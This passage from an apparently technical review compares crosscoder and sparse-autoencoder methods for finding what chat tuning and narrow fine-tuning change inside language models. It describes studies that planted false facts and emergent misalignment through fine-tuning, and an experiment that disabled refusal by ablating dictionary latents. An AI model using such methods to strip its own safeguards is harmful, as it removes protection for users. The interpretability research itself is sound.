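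Mistakes in measuring accuracy are a less likely explanation. Troitskii and colleagues report 86% for the distilled model on MATH500 with up to 7,500 tokens per answer, while Venhoff and colleagues report 94% with only 2,048. One team required an exact match and the other graded answers with a language model, which may explain some of the difference. With the lower figure, the hybrid would have recovered 1.5% of the gap instead of 1.2%.

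### A changed readout

The remaining explanation is that the base model has the representation but does not respond to it. This fits Ward and colleagues' results, since the same vector has an effect in only one of the models, and it also fits the hybrid's failure. Venhoff and colleagues include the readout in the "mechanism", so they would count a new readout as a changed mechanism even if the direction were entirely inherited. On this account, the two papers agree about Llama-3.1-8B much more closely in 2026 than they did in October 2025, and they now differ mostly over what "mechanism" means.

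The hybrid's null result covers more possibilities than Ward and colleagues' does. Ward and colleagues tried two vectors computed from averages, and the base model might respond to some other direction. Venhoff and colleagues searched for any direction in the base model that would make it write as the distilled model does. If their search was sound, adding a single vector at a time is not enough to make the base model produce the missing behaviour. But the search is the step most open to doubt, and it mostly targeted calculation and restating the question. Ward and colleagues' experiment is cruder, but it isolates backtracking and doesn't depend on training.

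Even so, their null result doesn't prove that the change lies in the later layers, because distillation also altered the layers before layer 10. If backtracking requires several signals at once, as Ward and colleagues suspect, the distilled model's early layers might supply the others. The base model would then fail to backtrack because it lacks those signals, even if its later layers could respond to the full set. To test this, one could feed the base model's layer-10 activations into the distilled model's later layers, with and without the added direction. If the direction increased backtracking there, the later layers would be enough to explain the difference between the models, whereas no effect would mean that at least part of the change is in the earlier layers.

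## Chat-only crosscoder features that the base model also has

Troitskii and colleagues distrusted their own labels of shared and exclusive latents because Minder and colleagues had found a flaw in such labels while studying chat tuning. Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Based on decoder norms, they classified 3,176 latents as chat-only. When they fitted those latents directly to the base model's activations, they found most of them there too.

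*Robustly identifying concepts introduced during chat fine-tuning using crosscoders* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, describes the crosscoder as having 73,728 latents and working on layer 13 of 26. Its norms fell into three clusters: base-only, shared and chat-only. Kissane and colleagues had already reported the same clusters for the same two models in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, using a crosscoder with about 16,000 latents. The clusters are therefore reproducible, but both teams used the original training penalty, so the penalty itself could still have produced them.

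This penalty, known as an L1 penalty, can make a shared concept look exclusive in two ways, which Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage and latent decoupling.

### Complete shrinkage

Take a single latent and hold its activation $f$ fixed. Suppose the base model's activations really contain an amount $b^* f$ along the latent's direction, and the crosscoder's base decoder restores an amount $b f$, where $b$ is the decoder's length. With squared reconstruction error and a penalty weight of $\lambda$, the part of the training loss that depends on $b$ is

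$$L(b) = \mathbb{E}\big[(b^* f - b f)^2\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[f]\,b = (b^* - b)^2\,\mathbb{E}[f^2] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[f]\,b$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens. The loss is lowest where its slope is zero:

$$-2\,(b^* - b)\,\mathbb{E}[f^2] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[f] = 0$$

A length can't be negative, so the learned coefficient is

$$b = \max\!\left(0,\; b^* - \frac{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[f]}{2\,\mathbb{E}[f^2]}\right)$$

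The penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the base model's true coefficient, and if the coefficient is smaller than that amount, the base direction disappears. The penalty subtracts the same amount from the chat model's coefficient, because the two models share $f$. A concept that is strong in the chat model and weak in the base model can therefore lose its whole base direction but only part of its chat direction.

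For example, suppose a latent is active on 10% of tokens, always with $f = 2$. Then $\mathbb{E}[f] = 0.2$ and $\mathbb{E}[f^2] = 0.4$. With $\lambda = 1.2$, the subtraction is $1.2 \times 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.3$. If the true coefficients are 1.0 in the chat model and 0.25 in the base model, the crosscoder learns 0.7 and 0. Including the full base contribution would add 0.06 to the penalty, while omitting it adds only 0.025 to the reconstruction error.

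The true coefficients give a relative decoder norm of 0.8, or 0.875 on Minder and colleagues' scale, which is below their chat-only threshold of 0.9. The learned coefficients give exactly 1 on both scales. The latent therefore looks completely absent from the base model, even though the base model has it at a quarter of the chat model's strength. The missing contribution becomes part of the base model's reconstruction error.

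The derivation treats one latent in isolation. In real training, the encoder and all the other latents adjust at the same time, so the formula explains the direction of the bias but can't predict how many latents the bias affects.

### Latent decoupling

Latent decoupling can happen even when a concept is equally strong in both models. Suppose one shared latent has activation $\alpha$ and directions $d^{\text{base}}$ and $d^{\text{chat}}$. A crosscoder could replace it with two latents that both have activation $\alpha$, one with only the base direction and the other with only the chat direction. Both reconstructions would stay the same, and so would the penalty:

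$$\alpha\,\big(\lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert\big) = \alpha\,\big(\lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert + 0\big) + \alpha\,\big(0 + \lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert\big)$$

The L1 loss therefore does not favor the shared latent over the two that could replace it. Judging by their norms, one of the two would look like a concept that fine-tuning removed, and the other like a concept that it added.

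The incentive for a crosscoder to split a concept is stronger when the two models use it in overlapping but different contexts. Suppose a concept has the same direction, of length 1, in both models. It is active with strength 1 on 100 tokens in both models, on 20 more tokens only in the chat model and on 30 more only in the base model. The most informative dictionary would have three latents, one shared for the 100 tokens and one exclusive to each model for its remaining tokens. A dictionary with two latents can reconstruct everything equally well, using a "chat-only" latent active on 120 tokens and a "base-only" latent active on 130.

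| | Three latents | Two latents |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty, before weighting | 100 × 2 + 20 + 30 = 250 | 120 + 130 = 250 |
| Active latents, summed over tokens | 100 + 20 + 30 = 150 | 120 + 130 = 250 |

Both versions have the same L1 penalty, but the two-latent version takes up one less place in a dictionary of limited size. A rule that counts active latents favours the three-latent version. In the two-latent version, the "chat-only" label is correct for only 20 of the latent's 120 tokens.

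Minder and colleagues looked for such pairs in the trained crosscoder by comparing the directions of chat-only and base-only latents. They found 109 pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60% of these pairs were active mainly in different contexts, and a few almost never overlapped. In those few, the two models represent the concept with nearly the same direction but use it on different text. The chat-only latent therefore reflects a real difference between the models, unlike the error in the example, but it is not a new representation.

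### Latent scaling

To check whether a latent is really absent from the base model, Minder and colleagues used a least-squares fit they call latent scaling. They take the latent's activation $f(x_i)$ on each token and its chat direction $d$, and find the single factor $\beta$ that best fits a set of target vectors $y_i$:

$$\beta = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \lVert \beta f(x_i)\,d - y_i\rVert^2 = \frac{\sum_i f(x_i)\,(d \cdot y_i)}{\lVert d\rVert^2 \sum_i f(x_i)^2}$$

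They compute this factor once with targets from the base model and once with targets from the chat model. The ratio $\nu = \beta^{\text{base}} / \beta^{\text{chat}}$ should be near 0 if only the chat model has the latent and near 1 if both models have it equally. Unlike the decoder norm, the factor is not penalized for being non-zero.

The two ratios use different targets because the two artefacts appear in different places. The target for the error ratio, $\nu^{\varepsilon}$, is what remains of the activation after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents, and a high value is a sign of complete shrinkage. The target for the reconstruction ratio, $\nu^{r}$, is the crosscoder's own reconstruction. A high value there is a sign of decoupling, because other latents already supply the same information to the base model. Minder and colleagues call a latent chat-specific if its error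 ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

Both ratios are needed because each misses one of the artefacts. In the shrinkage example, the base model's remainder contains 0.25 along the direction and the chat model's contains 1.0, so the error ratio is 0.25 and the latent fails. Its reconstruction ratio is 0 because the crosscoder reconstructed nothing along that direction for the base model. In the decoupling example, the error ratio is 0 because the base-only twin leaves no error, but the reconstruction ratio is about 0.83 because the base reconstruction contains the concept on 100 of the latent's 120 tokens.

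Latent scaling is limited because it compares the models only on tokens where the latent is active. If the base model has the same direction but uses it on other text, both ratios can be close to zero and the latent will look chat-specific. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell a newly learned latent from an old one whose activation pattern has shifted. A low ratio therefore means that either the representation or its trigger is new.

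The fit can also err the other way. Directions in a dictionary overlap, so an unrelated concept that is often active on the same tokens can raise the base coefficient. The thresholds are loose enough to allow some of this error. For example, a stricter threshold would have rejected a latent with a reconstruction ratio of 0.43 that the researchers present as a clear chat concept. This latent responds to questions about the model's own experiences and feelings.

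### How many chat-only latents survive

Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents failed at least one of the two thresholds. The 265 chat-only latents in Kissane and colleagues' crosscoder showed a similar pattern. About 18% of those 265 fell within the range that covers the middle 95% of shared latents, which suggests decoupling, and many had high error ratios, which suggests shrinkage. Some latents in each crosscoder clearly passed. Minder and colleagues found the same problem in L1 crosscoders for Llama 3.2 1B (1,844 chat-only latents) and Llama 3.1 8B (2,442).

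A separate test supports the regression. The researchers had a language model describe each latent from examples, then measured how well the description predicted where the latent would be active on new text. Among the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents, those with the highest ratios had much less accurate descriptions than those with the lowest. If the norms were right and the regression wrong, there would be no obvious reason for the latents the regression rejected to be harder to describe.

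The error ratio rises with how often a latent is active, with a rank correlation of 0.83, and the simple version of shrinkage doesn't explain why. Frequency cancels out of the shrinkage formula, because doubling the share of tokens on which a latent is active doubles both $\mathbb{E}[f]$ and $\mathbb{E}[f^2]$. Some other process, not yet identified, must also contribute to the high ratios.

### Counting active latents instead

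The researchers then trained a second crosscoder with BatchTopK, a rule that limits how many latents can be active and puts no penalty on decoder length. For a batch of $n$ tokens, it scores every latent on every token by $f\,(\lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert)$, keeps the activations with the $nk$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. With $k = 100$, a token had 100 active latents on average, almost the same as in the L1 crosscoder.

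The change removes the cause of complete shrinkage. In the worked example, nothing would push the base coefficient below its true value of 0.25, and the latent would no longer count as chat-only. The change also discourages decoupling, because a concept split across two latents takes up two of the available places instead of the one that a shared latent would take up.

| Category by norm | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
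|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |

At least 125 of the 134 chat-only latents pass both latent scaling thresholds, judging by the ranks that Minder and colleagues list for individual latents. No chat-only latent closely matches any latent that is shared or leans towards the base model. Many of the chat-only latents have clear meanings. One is strongly active when a user asks how to build a bomb and inactive when a user insults a nationality, while another does the reverse. A third responds to false statements. Dumas and colleagues show that it is active for a claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas and inactive for a claim that the tower is in Paris.

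The L1 crosscoder overcounts new latents, but the BatchTopK crosscoder probably undercounts them, so 134 is not a count of the concepts that chat tuning added. Minder and colleagues explain that BatchTopK is biased towards shared latents. A shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model reduces it by 1.2 in total, so BatchTopK selects it over an exclusive latent that reduces the loss by 1.0 in one model. When they removed this bias by choosing the active latents separately for each model, they got more chat-only latents, but the extra ones showed decoupling and did not increase the number that passed latent scaling. Dumas and colleagues later applied latent scaling to an SAE trained only on the chat model and found many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder had.

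A "shared" label is also weaker evidence of inheritance than it appears. In the L1 crosscoder, 90% of shared latents have base and chat directions with a cosine above 0.9, but only 61% do in the BatchTopK crosscoder. The other 39% have similar lengths in the two models but somewhat different directions. A note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reports that shared latents with poorly aligned directions often respond to a single token in a specific context. Minder and colleagues focused on the chat-only latents and mostly did not examine the shared ones.

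Many of the chat-only latents may reflect the format of a conversation more than its content. Chat models read special template tokens that mark where the user's message ends and the reply begins, a format the base model was not trained on. About 40% of the chat-only latents are active mainly on these tokens, and 67% have at least a third of their activity there. A latent could therefore be chat-only because chat tuning taught the model to collect information at the template tokens, even if the base model could already get that information elsewhere in the text.

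### The gap between base and chat outputs

The regression and the norms measure how well a latent fits the activations, so Minder and colleagues also tested whether the selected latents affect behaviour. They ran the hybrid of base activations and chat layers described earlier on 512 conversations and measured how much of its KL divergence from the real chat model each group of latents removed. They reported the first nine tokens of the reply separately (leaving out the very first), because the divergence there is more than three times as large as over the whole reply.

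The researchers took the 3,176 BatchTopK crosscoder latents with the most chat-leaning norms, to match the size of the L1 group, and split them in half by norm score. In the first nine tokens, the higher-scoring half removed 50% of the divergence and the lower-scoring half removed 6%. With the same split of the L1 crosscoder's latents, the two halves did equally well over whole replies, and the lower-scoring half did better in the first nine tokens. When the researchers ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the top half performed almost as well as the top half from BatchTopK.

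This is good evidence that latent scaling corrects a real error, because the regression never uses the model's outputs. It is weaker evidence about the 134 chat-only latents, because most of the 1,588 latents in the successful half fall below the chat-only threshold and are merely stronger in the chat model. The test therefore validates using the norm to rank latents, but does not show whether the threshold of 0.9 marks a real boundary.

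The hybrid also can't show that these latents are the only way to produce chat behaviour. When the researchers copied the chat model's complete activation at the template tokens and kept the base model's activation everywhere else, the result was as good as with the most chat-specific half of the latents, or slightly better. An experimenter can therefore transfer much of the difference between the models by copying activations at a few positions, without any dictionary.

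### What stays in the reconstruction error

With all their latents, the L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders each removed 59% of the divergence over whole replies and 78% in the first nine tokens. The L1 crosscoder therefore captured about as much of the behavioural difference as the BatchTopK one, and differed mainly in how it divided that information among latents. A good recovery score for a whole dictionary doesn't show that the labels on its individual latents are right.

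The crosscoder misses much of the difference between the two models. Minder and colleagues also ran the opposite hybrid, which keeps the base model's reconstruction and adds only the chat model's reconstruction error, the part of its activation that the crosscoder fails to reproduce. Over whole replies, adding this error removed slightly more of the divergence than adding the reconstruction had. Over the first nine tokens it removed less than half as much, so the crosscoders capture how the chat model begins an answer much better than how it continues.

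In their follow-up, Dumas and colleagues put both shares at about 60%. The shares add up to more than 100% because KL divergence is not additive, so two partly overlapping corrections can each remove more than half of it. The error has no latents and so no norms to compare, which means the crosscoder can't be used to tell whether the error's contents are inherited or new.

Sparse dictionaries can capture much of the missing information. Dumas and colleagues trained an SAE on the difference between the two models' activations, chat minus base, on the same text. The SAE's reconstruction recovered 88% of the gap, while its reconstruction error recovered only 30%. On their own, the chat-specific latents from this SAE recovered roughly 40% to 60% of the gap, compared with about 10% to 20% for those from the crosscoder and from the chat model's SAE.

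The difference SAE does better even though it explains less variance than the chat SAE (82% versus 91%). But a difference SAE can't easily replace the crosscoder as a test for novelty, because if chat tuning doubles the strength of an old concept, that concept appears in the activation difference just as a new one would.

### Relative norms in narrowly fine-tuned models

Chat tuning changes a model in many ways at once, and nobody has a list of those changes to check results against. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) used ten models, each fine-tuned to have one known peculiarity. Two had learned a false fact from synthetic documents, one about baking cakes and the other about a Kansas abortion vote. Six were trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or encouragement of extreme sports, and had become harmful more broadly, an effect called emergent misalignment.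 One had learned to hint at the word "gold" without saying it. The last had come to prefer cats after training on sequences of numbers.

In such models, an ordinary crosscoder tends to spend its capacity on the many concepts that both models share. Kassem and colleagues kept BatchTopK, reserved 20% of the dictionary for shared latents (a partition adapted from earlier crosscoders) and gave the remaining latents an extra task. Those latents, the set $N$, must predict the difference between the two models' activations:

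$$\mathcal{L}_{\Delta} = \Big\lVert\, (x^{\text{ft}} - x^{\text{base}}) - \sum_{i \in N} f_i\,(d_i^{\text{ft}} - d_i^{\text{base}}) \Big\rVert^2$$

They also had each model write replies to 100,000 prompts and ran both models on all the replies, so that the training text contained traces of the fine-tuning. For each of the ten pairs, they then used steering and ablation to test the three non-shared latents with the highest relative norm.

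In all ten models, at least one of the three latents had the expected effect. In the model trained on false baking advice, adding the latent's direction made it bring up oven temperatures in reply to unrelated questions. In the misaligned models, adding one direction increased harmful answers and subtracting it reduced them. The effect was weakest for the cat preference, where it was small unless the prompt asked about favourite animals. Ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders produced a working latent in only four or five models, and a version with designated shared latents did so in six. Removing the L1 penalty was therefore not enough to produce a working latent reliably when the change from fine-tuning was small.

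The agreement was better partly because Kassem and colleagues used the norm for a less demanding task. Minder and colleagues tested, for thousands of latents at once, whether a high norm score means that the base model lacks a concept. Kassem and colleagues used the score to choose three candidates and counted a success if any of them worked. They report that in most of the models only the highest-ranked latent had a causal effect, while the other two had no systematic effect. Judged individually, many of the latents they selected were false positives.

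The values are also far from 1. In a version trained without the fine-tuning data, the most extreme latent had a relative norm of 52.5, apparently a percentage, which Kassem and colleagues describe as comparable to their main results. At 0.525, the latent's vector is only about 11% longer in the fine-tuned model, so under the usual reading the latent is shared. The value is still informative because the rest of the distribution is so narrow. When the researchers applied the method to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, every non-shared latent fell between 0.492 and 0.506.

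Length may also be the wrong property to examine. The latents' base and fine-tuned directions had cosines centred near 0.2, so they mostly pointed in different directions. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.2 differ by a vector of length 1.26, yet their relative norm is exactly 0.5. The extra loss trains latents to account for a difference between the models, which they can do through a change in angle alone. The important latents may therefore have a small excess in length that doesn't measure how new they are.

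The kind of fine-tuning also matters. When training changes one narrow behaviour, one or two directions can account for most of the difference between the models, and researchers know what effect to look for. Chat tuning adds refusals, a persona, a conversation format and many other behaviours, each with its own latents, so no single steering experiment could confirm or reject the whole list of 3,176 latents.

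Kassem and colleagues also steered the base models, which usually changed their behavior. The baking direction made the base model agree that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, a claim it otherwise rejected. The main misalignment direction made base models give harmful answers. The researchers take such results as evidence of a capability that was present but normally inactive. For the false fact, a weaker conclusion is safer, because the added vector may supply the content of the claim. If so, the experiment shows only that the base model's later layers can turn that content into an answer. The fine-tuned model would then have inherited this ability, and only its production of the content without steering would be new.

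For chat tuning, this half of the evidence is missing because Minder and colleagues steered only the chat model. When they added the direction for harmful requests on a question about making cheese, the model at first refused to give instructions. With the direction for stereotypes, it warned about harmful generalisations. Steering base Gemma with the same directions would help show whether chat tuning also changed the readout, as distillation seems to have done for backtracking in Llama.

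## Base-model dictionaries that reconstruct a fine-tuned model whose features have changed use

Researchers have to train a new crosscoder for every pair of models, but SAE transfer reuses the base model's existing dictionary. When that dictionary also reconstructs the fine-tuned model's activations well, researchers usually conclude that fine-tuning added few new representations. More recent studies have looked at individual latents instead of the overall reconstruction score, and found that a fine-tuned model can activate quite different latents from the base model on the same text.

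### Transfer on Mistral, Qwen and Gemma

In a 2024 interim report, Kissane and colleagues tested whether SAEs transfer between the base and chat versions of three models, Mistral-7B, Qwen1.5 0.5B and Gemma v1 2B. They trained an SAE on the residual stream at a middle layer of each version, using text from the Pile, a large public collection, and then applied it to both versions of that model. The table gives the results on the chat models, also on text from the Pile.

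| Chat model | SAE trained on | Active latents per token | Loss recovered | Increase in loss | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Chat model | 101 | 99.01% | 0.08 | 69.2% |
| Mistral-7B | Base model | 126 | 98.85% | 0.10 | 60.9% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | Chat model | 27 | 95.75% | 0.43 | 76.1% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | Base model | 18 | 97.64% | 0.24 | 59.2% |
| Gemma v1 2B | Chat model | 60 | 99.40% | 0.06 | 79.1% |
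| Gemma v1 2B | Base model | 219 | 25.32% | 6.99 | −1,499% |

On Mistral, the two SAEs recover almost the same share of the loss, but the base SAE explains eight percentage points less of the variance and uses 25% more latents. The difference in loss looks tiny mainly because of the zero baseline, which makes the scale run from 1.70 to 10.37. The unrecovered share is more informative. It is 1.15% for the base SAE and 0.99% for the chat SAE, so the base SAE does about 16% worse. The base SAE also leaves 27% more of the variance unexplained. The chat SAE is therefore better on both metrics, and only the size of its advantage differs.

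On Qwen, which SAE is better depends on the metric. The base SAE recovers more of the loss than the chat model's own SAE, with fewer active latents, but explains 17 points less of the variance. Apparently much of the variance it misses has little effect on how the chat model predicts ordinary text. That variance could still matter for chat behaviour, which text from the Pile hardly exercises. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly found that SAEs trained on fine-tuned models had lower reconstruction error, but that SAEs trained on base models were far better at detecting machine-written text.

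Kissane and colleagues also tested Mistral and Qwen on about 50 instructions and the chat models' replies. On Mistral's replies, the base SAE recovered 97.4% of the loss and the chat SAE 97.7%, so the base SAE still transferred to text the chat model had written. On the users' instructions, the base SAE recovered 104% of the loss in Qwen, meaning the model predicted the instructions better from the reconstruction than from its own activation. Chat tuning doesn't train a model to predict the user's words, so a lower loss on them doesn't indicate a more faithful reconstruction.

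### Outlier tokens and Gemma v1

All these results exclude activations with unusually large norms. These occur on less than 1% of tokens, mostly the start-of-text marker and some newlines, but the SAEs reconstruct them very badly in the model they weren't trained on. When Kissane and colleagues included them, the variance explained by the base SAE fell from 61% to 32% on Mistral's chat model and from 59% to −160% on Qwen's. A negative value means the SAE did worse than always outputting the average activation.

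They repaired the Mistral SAE by training it further on 5 million tokens of the chat model's activations, compared with 800 million for an SAE trained from scratch. The repaired SAE explained 65% of the variance with the outliers included. The base dictionary was evidently a good starting point, but further training can change any latent's direction, so the repair doesn't show that the original directions were sufficient.

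The base SAE failed on Gemma v1's chat model even without the outliers. Kissane and colleagues found that the base and chat models have unusually different weights, which explains the failure but doesn't show whether the chat model gained any concepts. The SAE would also fail if fine-tuning had rotated many existing directions and later layers had adjusted to match. Poor transfer is therefore weaker evidence that a model gained new concepts than good transfer is evidence that it kept its old ones.

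### Good scores with different latents

Galichin and colleagues repeated the test on six newer pairs from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each model. Their SAEs had 65,536 latents, with up to 100 active on each token. Moving from web text to chat data increased the unexplained variance by about 5%, and moving from the base model to the chat model added another 2% to 3%. The base SAEs were about 9% worse than SAEs trained on the chat models.

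The paper doesn't specify whether these are relative changes or percentage points. If the unexplained variance starts at 0.20, a relative increase of 9% raises it to about 0.22, but an increase of nine points raises it to 0.29. The chat SAEs also had only a quarter as many training tokens as the base SAEs, so better-trained chat SAEs might have widened the gap.

Qwen2.5 was an exception, with very little degradation in any condition. Galichin and colleagues suggest this is because Qwen's base models had already seen many conversations in training. The metric might also be responsible, because a few enormous values in the residual stream can dominate explained variance, as Delisle and Tan (2026) show in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. Their SAEs for Qwen2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% unexplained when the calculation excluded the single direction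 along which the activations vary most. Leaving out the first token of each text removes this dominance in Llama 3.1 8B but not in Qwen2.5-7B.

The Qwen scores might therefore look stable because one huge component hides every other difference. Such a component can also make transfer look much worse if the base SAE misjudges its size, as the unfiltered results of Kissane and colleagues show. Measuring transfer with that component excluded would show whether Qwen really is an exception.

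### Measuring feature drift

Good transfer could simply mean that the two models have nearly identical activations. To test this, Galichin and colleagues ran both models of each pair on the same web text and kept only the tokens where their activations had a cosine below 0.9. These were 13% to 17% of all tokens, depending on depth. On them the researchers computed two ratios:

$$\text{ER} = \frac{\text{mean } \lVert x^{\text{chat}} - \hat{x}^{\text{chat}}\rVert^2}{\text{mean } \lVert x^{\text{chat}} - x^{\text{base}}\rVert^2}, \qquad \text{IR} = \frac{|A^{\text{base}} \cap A^{\text{chat}}|}{|A^{\text{base}} \cup A^{\text{chat}}|}$$

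Here $\hat{x}^{\text{chat}}$ is the base SAE's reconstruction of the chat activation, and $A$ is each model's set of active latents. The explained ratio (ER) was between 0.3 and 0.7. Since this is below 1, the reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. The intersection ratio (IR) was between 0.1 and 0.5. With 100 active latents in each model, this means the models shared about 18 to 67 of them.

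The researchers conclude that the chat models use old concepts in new places. The intersection ratio shows that the active latents changed, but the explained ratio is less convincing evidence that no new concepts were needed. At a ratio of 0.5, the SAE's error is half as large as the entire squared difference between the models, so it could easily include a new direction. Some of this error would occur on the base model too, because no SAE is perfect. Subtracting the error that the same SAE makes on the paired base activations would better estimate what the dictionary lacks.

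### A refusal direction built from base latents

Kissane and colleagues ended by asking why chat models refuse harmful requests and base models don't, if their residual streams are so similar. Galichin and colleagues tried to answer this for Gemma 2 2B. They computed a refusal direction in the chat model by subtracting its average activation on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones.

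They then looked for latents of the base SAE that were more active on harmful instructions than on harmless ones, once with the chat model's activations and once with the base model's. From the 64 highest-ranked latents in each list, they built the combination closest to the refusal direction, and tested both combinations in the chat model.

| | Latents chosen from chat activations | Latents chosen from base activations |
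|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Safe answers to harmful requests after ablation | about 10% | about 70% |
| Refusals of harmless requests after steering | about 50% | under 5% |

Without ablation, all the chat model's answers to these harmful requests were safe. Only 5 latents appeared in both lists of 64. This looks like what this report calls a new trigger, because the directions existed in the base dictionary but harmful instructions activated them only in the chat model.

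The reconstruction's cosine of 0.51 with the refusal direction means that the 64 latents account for only about 26% of that direction's squared length. Ablating this part at every layer is evidently enough to disable refusal. The other 74% might be irrelevant to refusal, or it might include something that the base model's dictionary lacks. Adding more latents wouldn't show which is true, because a dictionary with 65,536 directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions can reproduce almost any vector if it uses enough of them.

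The two models also received the instructions in different formats. Galichin and colleagues took the chat model's activations at the last token of its conversation template, and the base model's at a newline after the plain instruction. Minder and colleagues found that many chat-specific latents are active mainly on template tokens, so the format could account for part of the difference between the lists. Giving both models the same format would show how much of the difference comes from fine-tuning.

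### When a frozen dictionary gives different latents

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, draws a stronger conclusion from changes in latents. The study fine-tuned a separate copy of Gemma 3 1B IT, which was already instruction-tuned, on each of four tasks. It compared each copy with the starting model on the same examples, using SAEs that Google had trained on the starting model. The table gives the cosines at layer 22 of 26 for the largest dictionary.

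| Training task | Training examples | Cosine of activations | Cosine of latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 2,000 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Grade-school math | 2,000 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 2,000 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 50 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Chopra argues that because the SAE's weights are frozen, any change in its output reflects a real shift in the model's representations. Studies that track one dictionary through reinforcement learning rely on the same premise. The premise is partly right, because a frozen SAE always gives the same output for the same input, so the activations must have changed if the output did. But the latents can change a lot even if the activations change only slightly or still represent the same concepts.

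One reason is that these SAEs set a latent to zero unless its input exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 1, a drop of about 10% in the input, from 1.05 to 0.95, changes the latent from 1.05 to 0.

Near-duplicate latents can make the effect larger. Suppose an activation is the sum of ten perpendicular directions of length 1, each with its own latent. After fine-tuning, five of the latents stay active, and each of the other five gives way to a near-duplicate whose direction has a cosine of 0.9 with the old one. If the directions are otherwise perpendicular, the two activations have a cosine of

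$$\frac{5 \times 1 + 5 \times 0.9}{10} = 0.95$$

The latents have a cosine of 0.5, because only five of the ten are the same. These values are close to what Chopra found for logical inference, though in this example no concept is new and half of the active latents have been replaced by similar ones. The calculation shows that the two cosines alone can't rule out the same thing happening in Gemma, though it doesn't prove that it did.

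The activations also differ more than their high cosine suggests. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.96, the value at layer 22, differ by a vector 28% as long as either. At layer 7, where the cosine for the same task was 0.996, the difference is only 9%. Fine-tuning therefore changed the activations about three times as much at layer 22 as at layer 7, which could explain much of the fall in the latents' cosine from 0.874 to 0.557. The dictionaries are also less accurate in later layers. Delisle and Tan measured Google's SAEs for Gemma 3 1B at comparable sparsity and found 5% to 6% of the variance unexplained at layer 7 and 17% to 20% at layer 22.

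### How much turnover is normal

The set of active latents can change a great deal even when the model's weights don't. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, gave an unchanged model a noun such as "shovel" and then the same noun with adjectives in front of it, as in "yellow shovel". Adding adjectives typically made 20% to 60% of the noun's active latents inactive, so the latents for the phrase were not simply those for the noun plus some for the adjectives. In their main example, most of the lost latents that had been active in earlier layers had faded below their thresholds, with inputs now close to zero, and few had strongly negative inputs.

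This measurement gives a rough scale for feature drift, though it doesn't measure random noise, since an adjective changes what the noun refers to. With 100 active latents in each model, an intersection ratio of 0.5 means that a third of the base model's latents became inactive, which is well within the range that adjectives cause. A ratio of 0.1 means that about 82% did, which is above that range. Bolik and colleagues point out that in an SAE with a fixed number of active latents, every latent that becomes active must displace another. Galichin and colleagues used such SAEs, so some of the turnover they measured comes from the dictionary's design.

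Neither drift study reports the most useful control, adding random changes of the same size as the fine-tuning difference to the original model's activations. Only turnover beyond what these random changes cause would be specific to fine-tuning. Without this control, it is hard to interpret Chopra's finding that training on logical inference and math altered latents associated with programming code. Chopra takes this as a sign that fine-tuning disturbs unrelated concepts, but a general disturbance could also switch on or off whichever latents were near their thresholds. The percentages come from only 10 to 50 latents per task and layer, and the share classed as unrelated to the task often depends on the size of the dictionary. For tool calling at layer 22, it fell from 42.5% with the smallest dictionary to 12% with the largest.

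### Two dictionaries trained on the same activations

Instead of reusing the base SAE, researchers could train one SAE on each model and treat every latent without a counterpart as new. This risks the opposite error of counting old features as new, because two SAEs can differ even when they are trained on the same model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder weights and decoder direction both best matched those of the same latent in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each. Only 30% of latents were shared between SAEs with about 131,000 latents each, trained on the output of a feedforward network in Llama 3 8B.

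Some of the unmatched latents are meaningful. In a smaller model, Pythia 160M, one latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a description of it predicted its activity well. Its cosine similarity with its assigned partner in the other SAE was 0.10. If the second SAE had come from a chat model, this latent would have looked like a concept that chat tuning had removed.

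If 72% of the latents in a chat SAE have no counterpart in the base SAE, but 70% would have none after a change of seed alone, at most the remaining two percentage points are evidence of fine-tuning. A match is much more informative than a missing counterpart, because two latents in a space of thousands of dimensions are very unlikely to have a cosine of 0.7 by chance. The seed baseline also has to come from the same kind of dictionary, since Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between SAEs trained with an L1 penalty than between those with a fixed number of active latents, and less overlap in larger dictionaries. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) argues on theoretical grounds that such instability across seeds is to be expected.

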